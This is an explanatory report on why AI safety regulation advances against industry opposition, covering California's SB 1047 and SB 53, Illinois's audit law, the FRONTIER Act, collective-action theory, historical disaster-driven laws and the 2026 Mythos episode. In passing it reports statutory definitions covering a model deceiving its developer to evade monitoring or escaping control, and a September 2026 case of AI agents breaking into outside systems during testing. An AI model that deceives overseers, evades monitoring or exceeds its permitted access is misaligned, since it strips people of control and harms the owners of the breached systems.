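# Conditions under which AI safety regulation advances against entrenched opposition

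## What the rules would require, who opposes them, and why opponents start ahead

AI safety regulations are binding rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and require them to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents or allow outside audits. These steps were largely voluntary in the United States until 2025. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some of them, and members of Congress have proposed a federal version.

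Trade associations and the White House have fought several of these measures. Opposition is entrenched when organised interests have the money, access and allies in office to block, weaken or delay a rule over many years. Political scientists have long argued that such opponents usually win.

### The tools, from disclosure to shutdown

The mildest tool is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow such a plan. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The plans must address catastrophic risk,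 defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. SB 53 sets no further safety standard, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its plan, but not for writing one that is complete but lax.

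Incident reports give officials information that a company might prefer to keep private. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people face imminent death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

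Whistleblower protection helps employees speak up when their company does not report a problem. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. For example, if an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

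An outside audit is stricter, because the developer no longer checks itself. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require one every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether the precautions themselves are good enough, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July 2026 version. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

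Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, and it lets victims sue without waiting for an official to act. State frontier AI laws have mostly left it out. The Illinois legislature amended SB 315 to say that it does not create a way for private citizens to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, and California leaves enforcement of SB 53's civil penalties to its attorney general. In Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would create grounds to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

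The strictest tool is the power to block or correct a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after issuing a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would bear the burden of proof. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

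### Adoption, strength and enforcement

These tools can advance in three ways, each of which needs its own explanation. Adoption means that a rule becomes law. Strength at adoption is how much the rule demands when it becomes law. Enforcement means that officials apply the rule and companies change what they do.

California settled for weaker AI safety rules to get them adopted. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a shutdown mechanism and third-party audits, and it would have barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's SB 53, a year later, was narrower and centered on disclosure, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' briefing for senators on the final text. According to the same briefing, California's Department of Justice expected enforcement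 to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, but most of its duties, including audits, start only in January 2028, according to the National Law Review. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing, not catastrophic risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and the state replaced it with a narrower law before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

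### Who supports the rules and who fights them

The official record on SB 53 lists nearly fifty supporters and eight opponents. Small AI safety nonprofits such as Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, and labour federations, children's advocates, a few start-ups and the California Democratic Party also supported it. The opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. The number of supporters is a poor measure of their power, though, since many of them are very small.

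AI companies are divided. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill throughout, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet objected to the audits. Google, Meta and xAI did not respond to requests for comment for Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Republicans are also divided. The Trump administration has opposed state rules on frontier AI, including one a Republican legislator wrote in Utah.

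### The case against regulating

The opponents' strongest argument is that legislators cannot know enough to write good rules for AI. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the information they would need is too scattered and fast-changing to gather, and that since the printing press societies have marvelled at new technologies, then feared them, then regulated too much. He would rely instead on general law on negligence, fraud and contract, which judges can adapt case by case once real harms appear. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that an earlier draft of SB 53 used phrases with no clear technical meaning, such as evading human control, so a company could face investigation for what a model might do rather than for what it has done. General law handles many AI harms well, but it is weakest for the events that frontier laws describe, since a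 damages award after a mass-casualty attack comes too late and may exceed what the company could pay.

Opponents also object to the cost of compliance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that complying separately in each state burdens small firms most, and that a company might withdraw a product nationwide to avoid breaking one state's law. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example of conflicting rules: laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and it wants one national standard instead. However, most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws are very similar, and in California and Illinois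 the heaviest duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. These objections are stronger against broad laws like Colorado's first one.

Opponents also cite competition with China. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and OpenAI has told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake American AI by 2030. Abiri (2025) quotes these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to reject them. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that dropping safeguards to move faster therefore wins no lasting lead. An opponent could use the same figures to argue that even a short delay might erase the lead. The strength of that objection depends largely on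 how long a given rule delays a company, and publishing a plan takes far less time than waiting out a suspension order.

Rules also become outdated. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can steer a technology early on but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, changing course is difficult. A detailed mandate may fix early guesses in law. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is such a guess, because it measures computation rather than danger. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on them. This concern applies more to prescriptive standards than to disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the market-oriented American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right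 starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The last objection is that regulation ends up serving the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an outcome now known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery because, as Carvão and colleagues explain, regulators depend on companies for expertise, people move between the two, and companies help set the agenda. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 is a reason for suspicion, because a large company can absorb audit costs that would strain a smaller competitor. The revenue threshold partly answers this objection, but it does not help a rival that crosses $500 million just as it becomes a serious competitor.

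### Why a few firms can outweigh many citizens

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, for a net gain of $500 million. The firms are still likely to win. A firm that spends $1 million on lobbying breaks even if it lowers the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point, since one percent of $100 million is $1 million. A citizen who gives $1 to the campaign for the rule breaks even only if that dollar raises the rule's chance by ten percentage points, which no single dollar can do. The citizen also gets the $10 if the rule passes through other people's campaigning.

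Mancur Olson worked out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with large individual stakes organise easily, while members of large groups with small stakes tend to free-ride, each waiting for the others to act. Olson allowed that a large group can organise if membership brings a private benefit, as it does in a trade union, and that an organisation formed for another purpose can take up a new cause with little extra effort. AI safety is especially hard to organise around because nobody can identify the people saved by an avoided catastrophe.

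The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea in the 1970s by asking how widely a policy spreads both its costs and its benefits.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | Usual politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian | Few groups lobby; broad opinion decides |
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Organised sides fight and bargain |
| Many, a little each | A few | Client | The beneficiaries win quietly |
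| A few | Many, a little each | Entrepreneurial | The rule fails unless someone mobilises the public |

AI safety regulation belongs mainly in the entrepreneurial row because its costs are concentrated and its benefits are diffuse. The row is named for the person who builds a career or reputation by taking up the cause of a scattered public. Wiener, who wrote both California bills and won a seat in Congress in November 2026, fits this description. The classification can change, however. Mandatory audits create an auditing industry with its own reasons to lobby, which moves the issue towards interest-group politics. If the largest developers come to see a rule as a burden mainly on their rivals, the issue becomes client politics, with the result Stigler expected.

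### The path of a bill

American institutions add to the opponents' advantage because they have many veto points, stages at which someone can stop a proposal. The FRONTIER Act faces several of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral that day to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors must reintroduce it.

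A bill that leaves its House committee needs a House majority, then usually goes through a Senate committee before reaching the Senate floor, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so even a united party would need four Republicans. Losing a bill's Republican author is therefore risky, and Obernolte has not yet signed on to Trahan's plans for a stronger version. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president can veto it, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. Once the bill is law, companies can challenge it, or an agency's use of it, in court.

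Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage, while supporters have to win at all of them. If a bill had a 70 percent chance at each of six independent stages (two committees, two floor votes, the president and the courts), its chance of surviving them all would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Real stages are not independent, since a popular bill does better at every one, but opponents still have this advantage. Utah's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent the majority leader a letter calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

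Veto points protect existing law, so they can also work against industry. When industry's allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Three states adopted AI safety rules within ten months, although Olson's and Wilson's reasoning implies that such rules should rarely pass when there are this many places to stop a bill. One reason may be that the affected companies had little to lose. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. This explains California's law better than Illinois's, because Illinois legislators added a yearly outside audit over TechNet's objections and still passed the bill by votes of 110 to 0 and 52 to 5.

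## How timing decides whether a rule is still possible

Frontier developers had little to lose from California's rules in 2025. A larger industry will have more to protect and more money to spend, so the same rule may be harder to pass a few years later. But legislators who act early know less about what they are regulating. This tradeoff is known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the political side of this tradeoff as a race in which policymakers have to learn how to regulate a technology before the companies that make it become strong enough to stop them.

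### Regulation as a race

Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argues that most of a technology's harms become clear only through use, not in laboratory tests before it goes on the market, so officials learn about them as the industry grows. That growth also gives the industry political power.

In Callander's account, an industry has power when it can deliver votes to politicians, directly or through money and persuasion. Its power depends on how many voters work for it and its suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and where its voters live.

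The AI industry has plenty of money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but not give money to candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that they hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Callander treats crypto as a warning because its companies used their high market values to fund the largest political contributions of the 2024 US elections.

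The industry has fewer votes to offer. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in October 2025 that software engineers are few and live mostly in San Francisco, where they decide few national contests. Data centres give the industry a presence in more districts, but voters blame them for rising energy costs, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026).

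Delay can also harm innovation. The first companies in a market gain political power first and can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Callander expects later entrants to copy that approach so that nobody can turn the rules against them. The industry may then settle on whatever its first companies happened to try.

An example with invented numbers shows how short the opportunity to regulate can be. Suppose officials' knowledge after t years is t/6, and they can write a sound rule once it reaches 0.6, at year 3.6. Suppose also that the industry's power is 0.1 × 1.5ᵗ, growing by 50 percent a year, and that it can block any rule once its power exceeds 0.5, at about year 4.0. Officials then have just over four months to pass a law. If the industry's power grows by 60 percent a year instead, it can block any rule from about year 3.4, before officials know enough to write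 a sound one.

The example leaves out Callander's point that officials should also learn faster when growth is faster. At 60 percent growth, they would need to learn only about 5 percent faster to know enough by year 3.4. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, so the example cannot be used to predict when a real rule would be possible. But it shows that supporters who wait for better evidence can lose their chance to act on it.

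### Delegating early or dividing the industry

One of Callander's two remedies is for the legislature to give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes powerful. Legislators would need to decide only who should write the rules, which takes less knowledge than writing them. The veto points that usually help opponents of regulation would protect the agency, because the industry would need a supermajority in the Senate to remove the agency's powers. A clear assignment of authority would also stop companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator. Callander asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it.

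Callander concedes that the industry might capture such an agency. He thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would be harder to capture, and that it matters whether lawyers, economists or technical experts run it. A hostile president could also halt the agency's work, and a Senate supermajority rule would not prevent that. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff to stop most of their work, although Congress had not changed the law that created the bureau.

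Callander's other remedy is to keep the industry politically divided. Regulators could separate the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products, so that no single company has every source of power. In the illustrative example, halving the industry's power would delay its ability to block a rule from year 4.0 to about year 5.7, giving officials two years to act instead of four months. Rival companies might also give legislators useful information while lobbying against each other.

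AI companies have already divided to some extent without any such policy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and had more than $50 million in cash by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Divisions like this can change quickly. OpenAI supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and then backed Illinois's audit law in 2026. A deliberate separation would last longer, but it would require a fight with the industry. In earlier work, Callander and H. Li also found that competition makes it harder for policymakers to learn what companies know about potential harms, which casts doubt on the hope for better information.

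### How disasters reopen a closed window

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or alarm that draws public and political attention to a problem. It can make a rule possible again after an industry has grown strong enough to block it. In the illustrative example, the industry's power reaches about 0.76 in year five, which is enough to block any rule. If a disaster made siding with the industry so damaging for politicians that the industry needed a power of 0.9 to block a rule, officials would have until about year 5.4 to pass one. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that such opportunities are brief, which favours proposals already drafted.

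| Event | Harm | Law | Delay | Was a bill waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* explosion, April 1838 | About 150 dead or missing | Steamboat Act of 1838 | 73 days | Detailed proposals since 1836 |
| *Henry Clay* wreck, July 1852 | At least 70 dead | Steamboat Act of 1852 | 33 days | Yes, in the Senate |
| *Sultana* explosion, April 1865 | Over 1,700 dead | Steamboat Act of 1871 | Nearly six years | Congress was not in session |
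| Elixir sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | More than 100 dead | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | About eight months | Yes, since 1933 |
| Thalidomide, US news in July 1962 | About 10,000 children harmed, few of them in the US | Drug amendments of 1962 | 87 days | Yes, since 1961 |

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and tested the mixture for flavour but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The drug law of 1906 did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

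A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938 and to add a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

The United States narrowly avoided the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in other countries gave the sedative to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959, already had a bill in Congress, but his opponents had removed much of it by June 1962. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July, and President Kennedy signed a stronger law in October.

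The 1962 law is best known for requiring companies to prove their drugs work. This requirement came from Kefauver's bill and had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Public alarm was not enough to pass everything Kefauver had ready, and his proposals to lower prices by limiting drug patents failed.

A larger death toll does not guarantee a faster law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, compares three steamboat disasters. Congress acted within 33 days of the *Henry Clay* wreck, although deadlier accidents had happened in the preceding years. The note suggests that Congress acted quickly because the boat went down beside New York City and many victims were wealthy and prominent. The *Sultana* disaster killed over 1,700 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons.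 News of it competed with the end of the Civil War and Abraham Lincoln's assassination, and Congress did not meet again until December.

These cases show that a proposal that already exists can help Congress act within weeks or months of a disaster. They are not evidence of how often disasters lead to laws, because historians of regulation tend to study the disasters that did.

Opponents of regulation say that laws written after a scare are hasty and fit only the last accident. The Steamboat Act of 1838 supports the claim that they are hasty. It required inspectors to make sure that hulls and boilers were safe, but Congress did not define "safe" and let local judges choose the inspectors. The steamboat *Henry Clay* carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and an inspector had probably approved this.

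However, Congress passed the far more detailed 1852 act even faster. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Preparation seems to have mattered more than speed. By 1852 Congress had fourteen years of experience with a weak law, whereas in 1838 it had made little use of detailed proposals from the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia.

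The 1852 act limited boiler pressure but did not forbid racing, and it left enforcement to local officials, who let the *Sultana* sail overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler. The disaster that followed exposed the weakness of local enforcement, but Congress did not create a central inspection service until 1871, when it also gave inspectors the power to limit passenger numbers.

### What changed after Claude Mythos Preview

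On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely free of regulation. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company released it only to selected organisations. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. GZERO Media reported that administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April.

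By May the White House was considering government reviews of new models before release, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* named Mythos as the reason. An early draft of an executive order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The next version made the reviews voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with each model.

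Even the voluntary version met resistance, and on 21 May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning to relay a concern from parts of the industry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

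Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), offers developers a voluntary process in which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other partners. It also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that many companies had wanted a review shorter than 90 days.

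Mythos very probably caused this change. The order does not name it, but the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the order by describing models that find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help. The government may have acted quickly partly because the likely victims were already organised, unlike the people a future pandemic might kill. Banks have lobbyists and a cabinet department that listens to them, and the Treasury consulted them on the order, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

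The order changed little for the companies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5, and the company disabled both. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026). OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, CNA reported in *US lifts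 export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Critics with very different politics disliked this way of governing. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, called it "an ad hoc licensing regime" that depends on secret standards. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal law and policy institute, called the restriction on Fable 5 chaotic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggested that such wild swings strengthen the case for stable rules. On 26 May, 17 days before the export controls, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that opponents of a modest review process were in effect choosing "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later.

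Officials used export law because they had no statute written for the purpose, much as the FDA had relied on the word "elixir" in 1937. In July, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called this use of export law awkward and cited Mythos and Fable in support of his own bill, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The bill would require companies to report incidents and to prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

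The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, 107 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The same month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address catastrophic risks. Both bills are less closely connected to Mythos than the executive order is, since they cover much more than hacking. California and New York had adopted their frontier laws before the Mythos announcement in April 2026, so legislatures can act without a focusing event.

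More alarms came in September. AI agents from several developers had broken into outside systems during testing, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The break-ins were failures of control, whereas the concern about Mythos was that criminals or foreign governments might use such a model. The September alarms drew in lawmakers who seldom take part in AI debates, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Newsom's office announced that he had signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

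CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, six months after the Mythos announcement. Trump dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces". The alarms changed officials' proposals within weeks but did not remove the veto points.

The executive order also supports the objection that rules written after an accident are fitted to that accident. The government decides which models the order covers by testing only their hacking abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53, which legislators wrote before the scare, covers both dangers.

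### Whether to campaign before the public cares

Callander's race suggests supporters should act early, but Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates had acted too early. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave them access to politicians before AI systems could do most of what they feared. Rules against future dangers burden those they regulate at once, while their benefits are invisible, so opposition is easy to organise. In Leicht's view, the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 left behind opponents who knew each other and which arguments worked.

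He also thought that advocates had used up some of their credibility. Warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons had made the threat seem more urgent to some officials than the evidence at the time supported, which could make them doubt later warnings.

In February 2025, Leicht argued that voters approved of safety rules when pollsters asked but ranked other issues far higher, so politicians lost little by ignoring the subject. He added that Republicans had come to associate AI safety with the Biden administration. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published that September, he advised against creating a mass movement. He argued that the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws partly because public opposition looked spontaneous, and that opponents of regulation could easily dismiss a movement that safety funders had paid for.

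In the illustrative example, a premature campaign makes the industry organise sooner. If the industry's initial power were 0.12 instead of 0.10, it could block a rule from about year 3.5, just before officials know enough to write one.

The AI industry would probably have organised even without a safety campaign against it, although the launch of Leading the Future in 2025 seems to fit this account. Crypto companies built Fairshake without facing a comparable campaign, and Callander's theory predicts that a growing industry will turn its money into political power. AI companies also had many state bills on other AI issues to worry about.

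The early campaign also had benefits that Leicht could not have known about in 2024, because the failed bill helped to produce a later law. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Three months after it came out, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three.

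Leicht instead proposed building expert government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, whose advice would carry weight once the dangers were more concrete. This resembles Callander's early delegation, except that the institutes could advise and test but not compel anyone. Leicht acknowledged that his case for waiting is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without smaller warnings first. He also argued against waiting for a disaster, because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

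Mythos was a warning without a catastrophe, and it moved an administration that earlier arguments had not moved. This supports Leicht's view that a better opportunity would come once the risks were tangible. But legislators then needed something to propose. The FRONTIER Act uses outside audits, which California's early campaigners had put into SB 1047 two years earlier.

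## How supporters build coalitions and what they give up

California's 2024 AI safety bill required outside audits, but the law Governor Newsom signed a year later did not. Sponsors of contested bills often change or drop requirements like this to win allies or satisfy opponents, which usually weakens the bill.

### What a concession costs

Some additions win allies without weakening a bill. SB 1047 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which gave academics a reason to support a bill about large developers. To satisfy an opponent, however, the sponsor usually has to soften or remove a duty.

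Suppose a sponsor could score a bill's strength out of 10. A bill that scores 10 and has a 20 percent chance of becoming law is worth 2 points on average. If weakening the bill to 6 raises its chance to 50 percent, its value rises to 3. If weakening it further, to 3, raises its chance only to 70 percent, its value falls to 2.1. The sponsor also loses if opponents accept a concession and keep fighting, since a bill with a strength of 6 and the original 20 percent chance is worth only 1.2.

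Real sponsors have to guess at these chances. A weak law can also be worth more than its score, because other legislators may build on it later.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), required developers to write a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

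If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, although Anthropic expected it to clarify when existing law made developers share responsibility for misuse of their models.

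The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. In June it still provided for a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to accredit auditors. From 2028 a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee called these requirements "not onerous" and said they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

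Industry disagreed, and in August Wiener made his largest concessions, many of them at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing agency. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill had also required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, a promise about results. The new version required "reasonable care", a standard of conduct that courts already apply in negligence cases. Wiener tightened one provision by moving the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026, but auditors lost the power to hold up a release.

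The concessions partly won Anthropic over. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

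Other opponents did not change their position. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and repeated its support for federal regulation. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked California's legislators for the added flexibility but said that substantial problems remained. A business coalition told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Some people who wanted strong rules were also disappointed. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had come out of committee weaker.

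The business coalition objected mainly to the liability SB 1047 would impose, which it compared to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous vehicle someone later builds around the engine. This overstated the bill, since a developer who took reasonable care would not have violated it. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a model that strangers could download and modify, which was a serious problem for companies like Meta that publish their models' weights.

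The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records. News reports gave several other totals. In the Assembly, seven Democrats crossed party lines to vote no, and two Republicans did so to vote yes.

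Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine while the bill got weaker. The concessions may have prevented a worse result, but they came after opponents had already organised. Amodei also wrote in his letter that he thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two thirds needed to override him. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where a company used it. But he rejected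 two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might well need its own rules if Congress did not act.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that safety rules have to apply during development, because once a dangerous model is available, a government has no good way to enforce limits on what people do with it. Newsom's argument for regulating use makes more sense for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how an employer uses a model, than for help with a biological weapon.

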